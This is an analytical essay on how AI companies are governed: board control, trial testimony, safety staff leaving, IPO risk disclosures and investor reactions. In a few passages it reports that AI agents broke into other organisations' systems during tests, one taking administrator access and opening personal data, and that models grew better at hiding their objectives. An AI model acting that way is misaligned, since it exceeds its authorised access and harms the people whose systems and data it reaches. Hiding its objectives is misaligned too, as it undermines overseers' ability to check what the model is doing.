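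Rosenbacke and colleagues want companies to record who supplied the evidence for an important decision, who objected and who approved it before they act on the decision. An independent supervisor would read the full record, and the public would see a summary. The record would show, for example, whether finance staff argued for a release over the objections of safety staff. No AI company publishes such records, so outsiders mostly learn of these arguments when a lawsuit forces a company to hand over documents or forces its directors to testify.

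## Court records and past clashes over who can stop a company

One such lawsuit went to trial in the spring of 2026. Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and now controls a competitor, accused its leaders of abandoning the charitable mission he had helped to fund. Former directors and employees testified, as did the chair of OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee. Several described how OpenAI's nonprofit board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023 and had to take him back five days later. No other mission guardian at an AI company is known to have used a power this strong.

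### OpenAI's board crisis

The nonprofit's board had six members in November 2023: Altman; Greg Brockman, the chair; Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist; and three people from outside the company, Helen Toner, Adam D'Angelo and Tasha McCauley. The board fully controlled the for-profit company that did OpenAI's work. Microsoft owned 49% of that company but had no seat on the board. As Fried and Reiter (2026) recount in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry’s Risk*, OpenAI had warned its investors in writing to view their money "in the spirit of a donation".

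At noon on 17 November, the directors other than Brockman told Altman in a video call that he was no longer chief executive or a director. Microsoft had only a few minutes' notice. The board announced that Altman had not been "consistently candid" with it and named Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, as interim chief executive. Brockman resigned in protest.

The directors gave few details at the time. News reports cited by Fried and Reiter said that some directors thought Altman was selling products too hastily, that the board had learned of ChatGPT's release only afterwards, and that Altman had clashed with Toner over a research paper that praised Anthropic's approach to safety. McCauley gave a fuller account in a video deposition, parts of which Musk's lawyers played to the jury. According to Piedmont Exedra, a local news site, she described "buckets of concerns" about Altman, including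 lies, resistance to oversight and complaints from senior managers. She said the directors had "real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us".

According to McCauley, the board believed it could not oversee the company, on safety or anything else, if the chief executive misled its members. She said it was not trying to stop a particular model. The crisis is therefore better evidence of whether a nonprofit board can dismiss a chief executive than of how it would weigh a dangerous release against lost sales.

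Microsoft publicly promised to keep working with OpenAI while privately pressing for Altman's return. The venture investor Thrive Capital and other shareholders also campaigned for his return. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told the directors that their duty could not be to let the company die. One director replied that its destruction "could be consistent with the board's mission".

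On 19 November the board appointed another interim chief executive, Emmett Shear. Microsoft then announced that Altman, Brockman and some of their colleagues would join it to lead a new research team. The next day, about 700 of OpenAI's 770 employees signed a letter threatening to follow them unless the board resigned and Altman returned. Murati signed, and so did Sutskever, who had taken part in the dismissal and now said he regretted it. On 22 November the board agreed to Altman's return, and D'Angelo was the only director to keep a seat. Microsoft gained the right to send an observer to board meetings. Altman rejoined the board in March 2024.

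Microsoft influenced the outcome without having a vote. It offered jobs to Altman's colleagues, which made their threat to leave OpenAI believable because they could do so without giving up their careers. Amazon and Google, which hold Anthropic shares without general votes, could make a similar offer to Anthropic's staff.

### Employees' shares

OpenAI's employees also had money at stake. TIME listed the staff, "who held valuable equity in the company", among those who pressed for Altman's return. At the valuations in the share sales before and after the crisis, and ignoring dilution, an employee's $1 million of shares would have grown to about $2.8 million if the company survived.

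But moving to Microsoft would have left those OpenAI shares nearly worthless. For an employee who cared only about money, threatening to leave made sense mainly as a way to make the board back down, unless Microsoft would cover the loss. Employees may also have felt loyal to Altman, feared that OpenAI would collapse, or not wanted to be among the few who refused to sign. McCauley testified that directors had heard reports of Altman and Brockman phoning employees to say that there had been "an evil coup". That evidence is second-hand, but it suggests that employees were hearing Altman's side while the board explained very little.

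A list of who signed, with each person's shareholding, would help to separate these motives, but nobody has published one. Even that list would be limited evidence, because only about 70 people did not sign, and some of them may have been new or on holiday.

Shares can also discourage people from speaking out after they leave a company. In May 2024 Vox reported that, under OpenAI's exit agreements, departing staff could lose shares they had already earned unless they promised never to criticise the company. Altman apologised, and OpenAI released former employees from the promise.

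### Ben & Jerry's and its independent board

Fried and Reiter found only one earlier company that had taken investors' money and let self-appointed guardians overrule those investors for the sake of a conflicting mission. That company was Ben & Jerry's, the ice cream maker that the consumer-goods group Unilever bought in 2000. Under the deal, Unilever would choose the chief executive and control finances and operations, while an independent board would protect the social mission and the brand. Nine of the board's eleven directors chose their own colleagues and successors, and Unilever could not remove them.

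The two sides kept their disputes private for about 20 years. The board says it persuaded Unilever in 2008 not to close a factory in Vermont, and that the closure would have devastated the local economy. If so, the board could sometimes protect the mission without a public crisis.

In July 2021 Ben & Jerry's announced, over Unilever's objections, that it would stop selling ice cream in territory Israel had occupied since 1967. It would not renew the licence of its Israeli manufacturer, Avi Zinger, when it expired at the end of 2022. Israeli law did not allow Zinger to refuse customers because of where they lived, so the only way to leave the territories was to leave Israel too. Unilever said the brand would stay in Israel, and Ben & Jerry's independent board publicly disagreed.

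At least six American states ordered their pension funds to sell Unilever securities. New York's fund held $111 million of its shares. Unilever quickly lost almost $10 billion in market value, but it had also just published disappointing results. Its chief executive announced his retirement in September 2022, after investors had criticised him over several matters. The ice cream dispute was therefore not the only likely cause of the fall in value or of his retirement.

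Zinger sued, and in June 2022 Unilever settled by giving him permanent rights to make and sell the ice cream in Israel and the territories under Hebrew and Arabic versions of the brand. He could now continue the sales the directors had wanted to end, without needing Ben & Jerry's consent.

The directors sued Unilever the following month and settled in December. Unilever promised to buy almonds from a Palestinian collective and pay $5 million to humanitarian and human rights organisations. The settlement was a partial success for the directors, but the two sides were soon back in court over which organisations should receive the money.

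### Whether guardians do too much or too little

Fried and Reiter argue that mission guardians may do too much. They agree that guardians can also do too little, which is what critics, including those who predict amoral drift, usually expect. Shareholders can reward directors for profits, which are easy to measure, but nobody can measure benefits to humanity well enough to pay guardians for producing them. Investors also cannot replace guardians who choose their own successors. Such guardians may follow their own idea of the mission even when doing so harms investors and defeats the mission itself. Fried and Reiter call this combined harm "double trouble" and find it at Ben & Jerry's and OpenAI.

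Fried and Reiter recommend what they call a kill switch, which lets a large majority of shareholders remove the guardians. The threat of removal should keep guardians from doing anything that most investors would find intolerable. Fried and Reiter do not expect investors to use the switch when humanity is really in danger, partly because public criticism and government intervention might follow. They say Anthropic's version makes a similar crisis there much less likely.

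The evidence comes from three companies: Ben & Jerry's, OpenAI and Anthropic. It excludes Hershey and Novo Nordisk, whose controlling foundations depend on the companies' profits, and Patagonia, which has no outside investors. Those exclusions are reasonable, but three companies are too few to show that a kill switch works. Ben & Jerry's and OpenAI had guardians but no kill switch for a combined 33 years or so, and had two crises, or about one every 16 years. Anthropic's lack of a crisis in its first three and a half years is very weak evidence for the switch, because at that rate a company without one would get through the same period without a crisis about 80% of the time.

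OpenAI's guardians were also less secure than Fried and Reiter's description suggests. Investors had no legal power to remove them, but investors and employees together forced most of them out within five days. If fear of removal restrains guardians, fear of losing the whole staff should have restrained them too. Fried and Reiter could answer that the directors did not foresee the employees' threat but would have known about a written rule. Still, the case suggests that a company's staff can act as a kill switch even if its charter does not provide for one.

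If Mowshowitz read the October 2026 filing correctly, outside shareholders cannot overrule Anthropic's trust, so the company is no longer a test case for guardians whom investors can remove.

The claim that OpenAI became less safe is an inference. Sutskever and Murati, whom Fried and Reiter count among its more safety-minded researchers, eventually left to found competing companies. In *Harvard Law* (Gioino, 2026), a Fortune article, Fried said only that "it seems like overall safety has been harmed". The replacement board's creation of the Safety and Security Committee in 2024 is evidence against the claim. It is also hard to know what would have happened if the mission guardians had won. If the 700 employees had moved to Microsoft, they might have continued much the same work at a company with no mission guardian.

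Fried and Reiter disclose that Fried served as an expert witness in a confidential arbitration related to one of the disputes in their paper. Readers cannot tell which side engaged him, though this connection does not make their account wrong.

Fried and Reiter doubt that OpenAI's guardians will do anything drastic soon. Competitors have caught up, so holding back a model at OpenAI would now protect the public less, and engineers could take an abandoned project elsewhere. These are also good reasons to expect the guardians to do too little. Anthropic's general counsel, Brian Israel, told TIME in 2024 that what happened at OpenAI could not happen at Anthropic, partly because directors elected by its trust also owe duties to shareholders. That may reassure investors, but it also gives the trust's directors less freedom to act in an emergency.

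### What the committee's chair said under oath

The best evidence that OpenAI's current overseers do restrain it is Zico Kolter's testimony on 12 May 2026. According to the trial transcript quoted by Not For Private Gain, Kolter said the Safety and Security Committee had twice "sort of formally requested a delay of models" and had held up other models many times by asking for more information before its final review. Kolter also said nobody had pushed back.

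OpenAI has not disclosed which models the committee delayed, how long the delays lasted, or what danger prompted them. The committee already existed before the October 2025 restructuring, so the delays may have come before OpenAI's agreements with the two attorneys general. Kolter spoke of requests rather than orders. Managers may have accepted them because they knew the committee could insist, or because waiting a few days made little difference to them. A three-month delay to a model that OpenAI's competitors had already matched would be much stronger evidence that the committee can put safety above revenue.

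Bret Taylor, who chairs both the nonprofit's board and the company's, gave a different impression of the nonprofit's role. When asked whether it had staff for AI safety research, he called it a "grantmaking organization" and described the for-profit company as the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety". Not For Private Gain objected that this ignored the nonprofit's duty to oversee the company. Taylor may only have meant, correctly, that the nonprofit does no technical research.

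Two months after Kolter testified, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face's systems. Not For Private Gain reports that staff connected suspicious activity with an internal test on 27 June but advised that stopping it "was not required". No public record shows whether that advice reached the committee. OpenAI later said that the committee would oversee its investigation. The committee's own conduct could be at issue in that investigation.

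### Other testimony about OpenAI

Rosie Campbell, a former OpenAI employee who worked on a team studying the risks of artificial general intelligence, testified that the company had become more focused on products and less on research. She told the jury that OpenAI dissolved her team and another that worked on keeping AI under human control. She also testified that the directors who joined after the 2023 crisis lacked their predecessors' experience with safety. She left because she saw no other job at OpenAI where she could do the work she wanted.

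Campbell also said that Microsoft, an investor in OpenAI, had released a version of GPT-4 in India through Bing before OpenAI's Deployment Safety Board had evaluated it, according to TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope*. She did not think that model was very dangerous, but she wanted OpenAI to follow its procedures reliably before models became more powerful. Under questioning from OpenAI's lawyers, she agreed that, in her "speculative opinion", OpenAI's approach to safety was better than that of Musk's xAI.

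Musk's lawyers also called David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School, as an expert on nonprofits. They asked him to assume that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review and falsely told others that it did not need one. Schizer said that no nonprofit board should accept such conduct, even if the model turned out to be safe. His opinion is useful for judging what directors ought to do, but it does not show that Altman did what the lawyers alleged. Schizer charged $1,500 an hour and estimated that he would earn $300,000 to $375,000 from the case.

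Musk's lawyer asked Altman in cross-examination whether he had misled people in business, DW reported. Altman replied, "I believe I am an honest and trustworthy businessperson." The lawyer pointed out that this did not answer the question and asked again, and Altman said, "I do not think so." Taylor testified that Altman had "been forthright with me and the other board members", as reported in The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *In a trial pitting him against Elon Musk* (2026). Taylor joined the board after the 2023 crisis, so his statement does not contradict McCauley's account of what happened earlier.

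### What the verdict decided

On 18 May, the nine jurors took less than two hours to find unanimously that Musk had sued too late, according to WNYC's *Jury dismisses all claims in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI*. Musk had filed the case in 2024, and the law set a three-year limit. The jury was only advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted its finding and dismissed the case. The dismissal covered Musk's claim that Microsoft had helped OpenAI break its charitable obligations, according to Fortune's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in suit against OpenAI* (2026).

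Because of the time limit, the jurors did not decide whether OpenAI had betrayed its mission. They also did not decide whether Microsoft had helped it do so, or whether Musk had acted improperly by trying to hire away OpenAI's staff, as OpenAI argued, according to Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring*. The judge had also told the lawyers that this was "not a trial on the safety risks of artificial intelligence", ABC News reported. The verdict therefore does not show whether OpenAI's guardians did their job well. Musk dismissed it as a "calendar technicality" and said he would appeal.

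Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* reports that Musk asked the court to remove Altman and Brockman from their posts and to undo OpenAI's restructuring. If Musk had sued in time and won, a judge might have ordered Altman's removal, which the board could not make last in 2023. Employees could still have threatened to leave, but they could not have pressured the judge to resign as they had the board.

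### Dismissals and resignations

Safety staff can object to a decision from inside a company, but they risk losing their jobs. On 9 October 2026, OpenAI announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The company accused them of a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found that they broke company rules on sensitive information, according to the Associated Press (*OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, October 2026).

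The three dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said he was told that the problem was how he had communicated with METR, an outside organisation that evaluates AI models. He said that talking to METR was part of his job. In a letter, the three said they feared that OpenAI's messages about the dismissals had discouraged other staff from disagreeing openly about safety. OpenAI replied that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

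Both accounts could be partly true. The researchers might have broken a rule on confidential information while trying to get a safety problem fixed, and the company might have enforced that rule more strictly than it would have in a less awkward case. An outsider can't judge this without the rule, the messages to METR and examples of how OpenAI had treated similar breaches, none of which is public.

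Other critics resigned. Jan Leike, who helped lead OpenAI's safety work, left in May 2024 and wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Altman acknowledged that OpenAI had more to do. By early October 2026, David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also resigned and called the company's culture "broken", according to Digital Market Reports in *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns...* (October 2026). OpenAI said it was strengthening its controls and that it slowed down when necessary.

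Jacob Coxon, a researcher, resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, warning that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly, the nonprofit Center for AI Safety reported in *AISN #81* (September 2026). It also reported that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, considered the danger serious too but stayed. He personally put the risk of extinction within a decade above 10%, though he considered current models low-risk.

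The number of such resignations is a poor measure of how safe a company is. OpenAI and Anthropic attract people who care about AI risk, and those people are likely to protest when a decision disappoints them. A company that never hired such people would have no resignations of this kind. The effects of departures are also disputed. Fried and Reiter count the loss of safety-minded researchers as damage to OpenAI's mission, whereas the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio's *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (October 2026) urged such people to leave.

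People who resign decide what to write about and what to leave out. Nobody cross-examines them, and exaggerating is not a crime, although a false accusation can lead to a lawsuit. They may also be moving to a competitor, as Leike did when he joined Anthropic. But leaving can cost them pay and shares, which is some reason to think they mean what they write.

A witness at a trial must answer the other side's questions, and lying under oath is a crime. Lawyers can also compare the answers with emails and minutes. That is how the public learned both Campbell's criticism of OpenAI and her lower opinion of xAI, which she might not have volunteered in a letter. Witnesses can still forget, repeat rumours or describe events in their own favour, and each side calls the people it expects to help its case. Musk's lawyers had no reason to ask Kolter for every detail of the two delayed models, because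 their case was about a charity's money. If the three dismissed researchers sued OpenAI, lawyers could question both them and the managers who dismissed them, and a court could order the company to produce the messages to METR.

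## What companies tell investors and how investors respond

When a company sells shares to the public, American law lets buyers in the offering sue if the prospectus misstated or omitted an important fact, even by honest mistake. Once the company is listed, outside shareholders also get votes, and the market prices the company every trading day. Any of these pressures might make an AI company more careful. SpaceX and Anthropic both went public in 2026, so there is now some evidence on whether the pressures have that effect.

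### Why a prospectus lists risks

*Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors* (Chakravorti, 2026) traces the modern prospectus to the speculative manias of the railway age. The prospectus was meant to tell investors what could go wrong for them, and that is still all it has to do. A company must describe a risk if a reasonable investor would want to know about it. If a chatbot might do $10 billion of harm to strangers, but courts would make its developer pay only $100 million, investors mainly need to know about the $100 million.

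Listing a risk also helps protect the company from later lawsuits, as Satter, Wang and Dastin explained for Reuters, and does not mean that the company expects the risk to come true. Shareholders who lose money will find it harder to claim that they were not warned. The company gets this protection whether or not it fixes the fault it describes.

The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) can question a filing and delay it until the company answers, but it does not decide whether the business is safe. The cover of Anthropic's prospectus includes the standard notice that the SEC has neither approved the shares nor judged whether the document is accurate or adequate.

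### Grok's troubles as a risk to SpaceX

In April 2026 Reuters obtained SpaceX's prospectus, in which the company told investors about "allegations that our AI products were used to create nonconsensual explicit images" and mentioned sexualised content representing children. SpaceX said that agencies around the world were investigating and that it could face lawsuits, government action and "loss of access to certain markets, which has occurred in the past". It described the images as something people did with Grok, although xAI had promoted a "spicy" mode.

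Satter and colleagues could not establish whether a country might shut out all of SpaceX or only xAI. The difference matters because Starlink earns most of SpaceX's profits. There is a precedent in Brazil, where a judge froze Starlink's local bank accounts in 2024 over fines that X had not paid, even though the two were separate companies. Now that SpaceX owns both, its shareholders have a stronger reason to care about Grok's behavior, since a regulator who objects to Grok could threaten Starlink's much more profitable business.

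There is little sign that investors acted on this information. They bought $85.7 billion of shares in June, knowing about the investigations. They may have paid slightly less as a result, but Grok was a small part of what they were buying.

### Anthropic's warnings

Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, counted 69,800 words in Anthropic's list of risks, compared with 15,600 in the list in Meta's IPO prospectus. Length alone is a poor measure of candour, because the second-longest list in that comparison, at 50,400 words, came from Quantinuum, which makes quantum computers.

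Anthropic's S-1 filing contains unusual warnings to investors. *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company warned of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and said its models had become better at hiding their objectives, which might make it harder to measure whether they behave as intended. It also warned that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophe, which is consistent with Trout's estimate that commercial insurers could cover only about $20 billion.

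Anthropic also disclosed that four of its models had broken into other organisations' real systems during cybersecurity tests. One model found a password, used it to gain administrator access, changed settings and opened someone's personal information. Anthropic said it had found no evidence that the models were pursuing goals of their own or trying to escape oversight.

The company told investors that its dispute with the Pentagon could cause "significant reputational harm" however the courts ruled, and that customers might delay purchases or demand extra protection in their contracts. The prospectus therefore presents both a safety commitment and having too few safeguards as possible costs to shareholders.

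Anthropic also warned that its safety assessments might lead it to delay a release, restrict access or keep a model from general use (Sharma, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO filing raises a costly question*). This kind of disclosure could make it easier for a company to be cautious. When Anthropic delayed its next model a month later, shareholders could not easily claim that it had promised them uninterrupted growth.

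Mills considers these the most extreme risk factors in the history of stock-market listings, whereas Mowshowitz thinks that Anthropic played down both the danger and its own willingness to pay for safety. Both can be right, because few companies have ever told investors that their product might threaten humanity, but "could pose" is much milder than the 10% to 25% probability that Dario Amodei has publicly given for AI destroying humanity.

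Mowshowitz also found a more awkward passage in the prospectus, in which Anthropic told investors that it would lose to its competitors unless it achieved recursive self-improvement, meaning the use of AI to build better AI. On 30 November, eleven days after the shares began trading, Amodei asked lawmakers to limit recursive self-improvement. The two positions are compatible, because a limit on every company would not put Anthropic behind its competitors. But a shareholder who believed the prospectus would have good reason to oppose any limit that applied only to Anthropic.

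### What critics found missing

Chakravorti, a business school dean at Tufts University, criticizes Anthropic's prospectus for covering the risks AI poses to shareholders but not to everyone else. He compared the prospectus with a register of 103 AI risks that he compiled with the charity Oxfam. Anthropic mentioned people's overreliance on AI once and didn't mention the loss of human skills. He wants the company to publish a separate "Public Risk Statement" covering harm to people other than shareholders.

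Anthropic was not responsible for some of Chakravorti's examples, such as a Dutch fraud-detection algorithm that wrongly flagged people, so it was not at fault for leaving them out of its prospectus. His general point is stronger. As a public benefit corporation, Anthropic already has to report periodically on how it has served the people its conduct affects, and Chakravorti finds that it describes its efforts more than its results. He also quotes Anthropic's warning that its public statements about AI risk "may be used against us in litigation". The threat of lawsuits gives a company reason to disclose more in its prospectus, but may also lead it to say less elsewhere.

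SpaceX faced a more conventional complaint, that it had left information out of its IPO filing. SOC Investment Group, which advises union-affiliated pension funds, wrote to the SEC on 16 June, four days after SpaceX's shares began trading. According to Bloomberg Government's *SpaceX IPO Filing Draws Investor Scrutiny Over xAI Omissions* (2026), SOC said that most of xAI's co-founders had left between February and late March, and that SpaceX had not told investors about the departures or about Elon Musk's post in March that xAI was "being rebuilt from the foundations up".

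SOC's concern was financial: SpaceX had bought xAI at a reported value of $250 billion, and when key staff leave a business, accountants may need to check whether it is still worth its recorded value. SpaceX had warned in general terms about changes in personnel. SOC owned no SpaceX shares and had criticised the company before. Former employees had also linked some of the departures to disputes over safety, so investors would have learned something about safety as well as value if companies had been required to disclose the loss of senior staff.

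OpenAI has not yet published a prospectus. In *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status*, Aguilar and Bracy (2026) argue that the SEC should delay the company's public offering or attach conditions to it until OpenAI fully discloses the risks of its structure. They belong to EyesOnOpenAI, a coalition of more than 50 nonprofit, labour and philanthropic organisations. The risks they list include the Foundation's control of the board and the unclear limits of its safety powers. They add that no independent appraiser confirmed that the Foundation received a fair price in the restructuring, so a court or regulator might later make the company hand over more shares. California's attorney general has told the coalition that an investigation of OpenAI is under way.

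These are real risks to a buyer, and asking OpenAI to disclose them is a modest request. But fuller disclosure might lower the price investors will pay, and Fried thought that OpenAI might respond to a low valuation by asking the attorneys general to relax its terms.

### What shareholders vote for

After a company goes public, its shareholders can put proposals to the annual meeting. In most proposals they ask only for a report, and the board can usually ignore the result even when a proposal passes. The vote percentages still show what investors want, once the founders' votes are excluded.

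If Mark Zuckerberg holds 61% of Meta's votes and opposes a proposal that gets 15% of the total, all of its support comes from the other 39%. The proposal fails even though about 38% of outside votes (15 ÷ 39) supported it. The table applies the same calculation to some real votes. In 2023 and 2024, the investment firm Arjuna Capital asked Microsoft, Meta and Alphabet to report on the risks of false information created or spread by AI.

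| Company and date | What the proposal asked for | Share of all votes | Founders' votes | Share of other votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, December 2023 | Report on AI and false information | About 21% | No controlling founder | About 21% |
| Meta, May 2024 | Report on AI and false information | About 17% | About 61% | About 44% |
| Alphabet, June 2024 | Report on AI and false information | About 18% | About 51% | About 37% |
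| Microsoft, December 2024 | Report on where its AI training data comes from | About 36% | No controlling founder | About 36% |
| Meta, May 2026 | One vote for every share | 26.5% | About 61% | About 68% |

The last column is calculated as if the founders opposed every proposal and all other shareholders voted. Some shareholders never vote, so support among the non-founders who did was somewhat higher.

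Founder control alone did not decide any of the AI votes. More than half of the outside votes at Meta and Alphabet went against the proposals or were never cast, and at Microsoft, where no founder could block a proposal, the same request won less support. This counts against the theory that diversified funds will press for caution. Vanguard, one of the largest shareholders in all three companies, reported supporting none of about 400 environmental and social proposals at American companies in the year to June 2024. Funds may have thought the companies already published enough. But a report costs very little, so investors who will not vote for one seem unlikely to vote for a delay that costs billions.

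Meta's outside shareholders gave much more support to increasing their own power than to the AI report. About two-thirds of their votes backed equal voting rights in 2026, while well under half had backed the report in 2024.

Companies sometimes do some of what a proposal asked for after it fails, though it is hard to know why. Microsoft published its first yearly report on responsible AI in May 2024, five months after the first vote in the table, but it had promised the White House that report before the vote.

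Proposals at the two newly listed companies have little chance either, because Musk at SpaceX and the co-founders at Anthropic can outvote everyone else.

Shareholders could sue instead, but that is also difficult. Sharma reports that outside investors who want to enforce the terms of Anthropic's trust must hold at least 10% of a defined pool of votes for a year and keep them throughout the lawsuit. Investors who first bought shares in the November offering could not qualify before November 2027.

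### Two bad days for Alphabet

Shareholders who dislike a decision can also sell. Alphabet's share price has twice fallen sharply after an embarrassing AI mistake.

In February 2023 Google advertised Bard, the forerunner of Gemini, with an answer that wrongly credited the James Webb Space Telescope with the first picture of a planet outside the solar system. Alphabet's shares fell by almost 8% on 8 February, a loss of about $100 billion in market value. The error had harmed nobody, but Microsoft had shown off its new AI search engine the day before, and investors feared that Google was falling behind. Such a reaction could give companies reason to test their advertisements more carefully and also to move faster.

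The second fall in Alphabet's shares came on 26 February 2024, after Gemini generated inaccurate historical pictures. The shares lost a little over 4%, although Google had suspended the feature four days earlier. They recovered within about two months of each fall.

Prices rise and fall all day for many reasons, so economists use a method called an event study to isolate the effect of a piece of news. They take perhaps a year of earlier prices and work out how the share usually moves with the market:

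expected change = *a* + *b* × market change

Here *a* is the share's usual drift and *b* is its sensitivity to the market. The abnormal change is the actual change minus the expected one. On the day Alphabet's shares fell over Bard, the Nasdaq index lost about 1.7%. If *a* was close to zero and *b* was 1, Alphabet's expected loss was also 1.7%, which leaves an abnormal fall of roughly 6 percentage points to attribute to the news. Alphabet's unexplained daily moves are usually between 1% and 2%, so a fall that large is very unlikely to be chance.

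The method shows that something unusual happened that day, but it cannot divide the 6 points between Google's error and Microsoft's announcement because investors were reacting to both.

### Anthropic's rise after its delay

Anthropic's announcement on 30 November 2026 looks like the opposite case. Along with the training delay, Amodei said the company was moving more than 100 staff from building models to work such as alignment and security. The shares opened about 7% higher, according to Nolan's *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (2026). EconoTimes reported in *Anthropic Shares Rise 15.86% as U.S. Stocks Finish Higher* (2026) that they closed up 15.86%, while the Nasdaq gained 1.45%. With about 17 billion shares, the gain added roughly $250 billion to the company's value.

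If *b*, the shares' sensitivity to the market, is 1, the abnormal rise was 14.4 points; if it is 3, the rise was 11.5. But nobody could estimate *b* properly, because the shares had traded for only six days before the announcement. A gain of 14 points was also not far out of the ordinary for these shares, given how much they had already moved. Anthropic sold them at $83, and they closed the first day at $97.17 even though the Nasdaq fell 2.3%, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Shares Close 17% Above IPO Price After Early Retreat* (2026). They fell 8.5% the next day, dropped as low as $73.85 the following week, and rose 10.98% on the Friday before Amodei's essay appeared.

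Other news could also explain the rise. Nolan describes rumours that weekend that Anthropic had made a breakthrough in defeating encryption, and MarketWatch's *Anthropic's stock keeps rising* (2026) notes that investors were expecting a cybersecurity announcement. Some technology companies with no part in the delay rose too, including the data storage makers Seagate and Western Digital, which each gained more than 10%. More than half of Anthropic's gain came after the market opened, by which time investors could already have read about the delay.

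EconoTimes' *Anthropic Shares Hit Record Intraday High as Some Cybersecurity Stocks Rise* (2026) reported that the shares reached a record $123.18 on 3 December, 67% above the previous week's low, amid more news about cryptography. The safety of Anthropic's models cannot have changed nearly as much in that time.

Even a perfectly measured reaction would be a poor guide to safety, because a share price reflects the profits that investors expect, and most of the harm from a disaster would fall on other people. Suppose the delay cut the chance of a $1 trillion disaster by a tenth of a percentage point, a benefit to society worth $1 billion. If Anthropic would have to pay for a tenth of the damage, the delay would be worth $100 million to its shareholders. That is less than a hundredth of 1% of the company's value, which is too small to detect in a price that moves by 10% in a day.

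Prices also respond only to surprises. Ygal Arounian, an analyst at the investment firm Wedbush, told clients that expectations already included short delays because of Anthropic's record. Arounian expected no "material impacts" on revenue unless the delays grew longer. Some investors may have taken the delay as a sign that the next model would be very powerful.

### What investors have punished

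Many of the worst incidents did not affect a share price because the companies responsible were private. xAI had no listed shares when Grok was producing sexualised images, and OpenAI had none when its models broke into Hugging Face's systems. Private investors' decisions are the nearest substitute, and they show little punishment for recklessness. xAI announced a $20 billion funding round during the Grok scandal. OpenAI has had more difficulty raising money. It cut its target from $30 billion at a $1.4 trillion valuation to $20 billion at $1.25 trillion, according to a Financial Times report cited by MarketWatch. But investors' reported concerns were the valuation and OpenAI's ability to raise cash, not safety.

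Criticism of a company's safety record does not seem to worry investors much either. Days before Anthropic's listing, a coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety said Anthropic was not a safe AI lab, and more than 100 people protested outside its headquarters on the day of the listing. The shares still closed 17% above the offer price. Anthropic had sold them at a lower valuation than many people expected. The criticism may have contributed to that, but the falling market for technology shares is a simpler explanation. AiSeek's *Anthropic closes at $106.45, its highest price since its Nasdaq listing* (2026) describes a broad fall in technology shares over those weeks.

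The clearest examples of investors punishing a company are the two falls in Alphabet's share price, which followed mistakes that made a product look worse than its competitors'. So far, then, investors have mainly punished bad publicity, and only when it threatened sales. Better evidence would come from studying many incidents at listed companies. If AI shares typically move 4% a day for unrelated reasons, a researcher would need about 64 incidents to distinguish an average fall of 1% from chance.

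Investors have not punished caution either, but no listed AI company's caution has yet cost them much. Sharma suggests that boards work out what a 90-day delay would cost before they approve a launch. Anthropic could easily afford one. Losing all its sales for a quarter, at its third-quarter rate of $16.8 billion, would use up about 7% of the cash it held after the November share sales. OpenAI is losing money and struggling to raise more, so it would find the same delay much harder to afford.

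Anthropic has said it may extend its pause beyond January if it is not satisfied with its progress. A long extension would test its shareholders' patience more, because that is when Arounian expects revenue to suffer.
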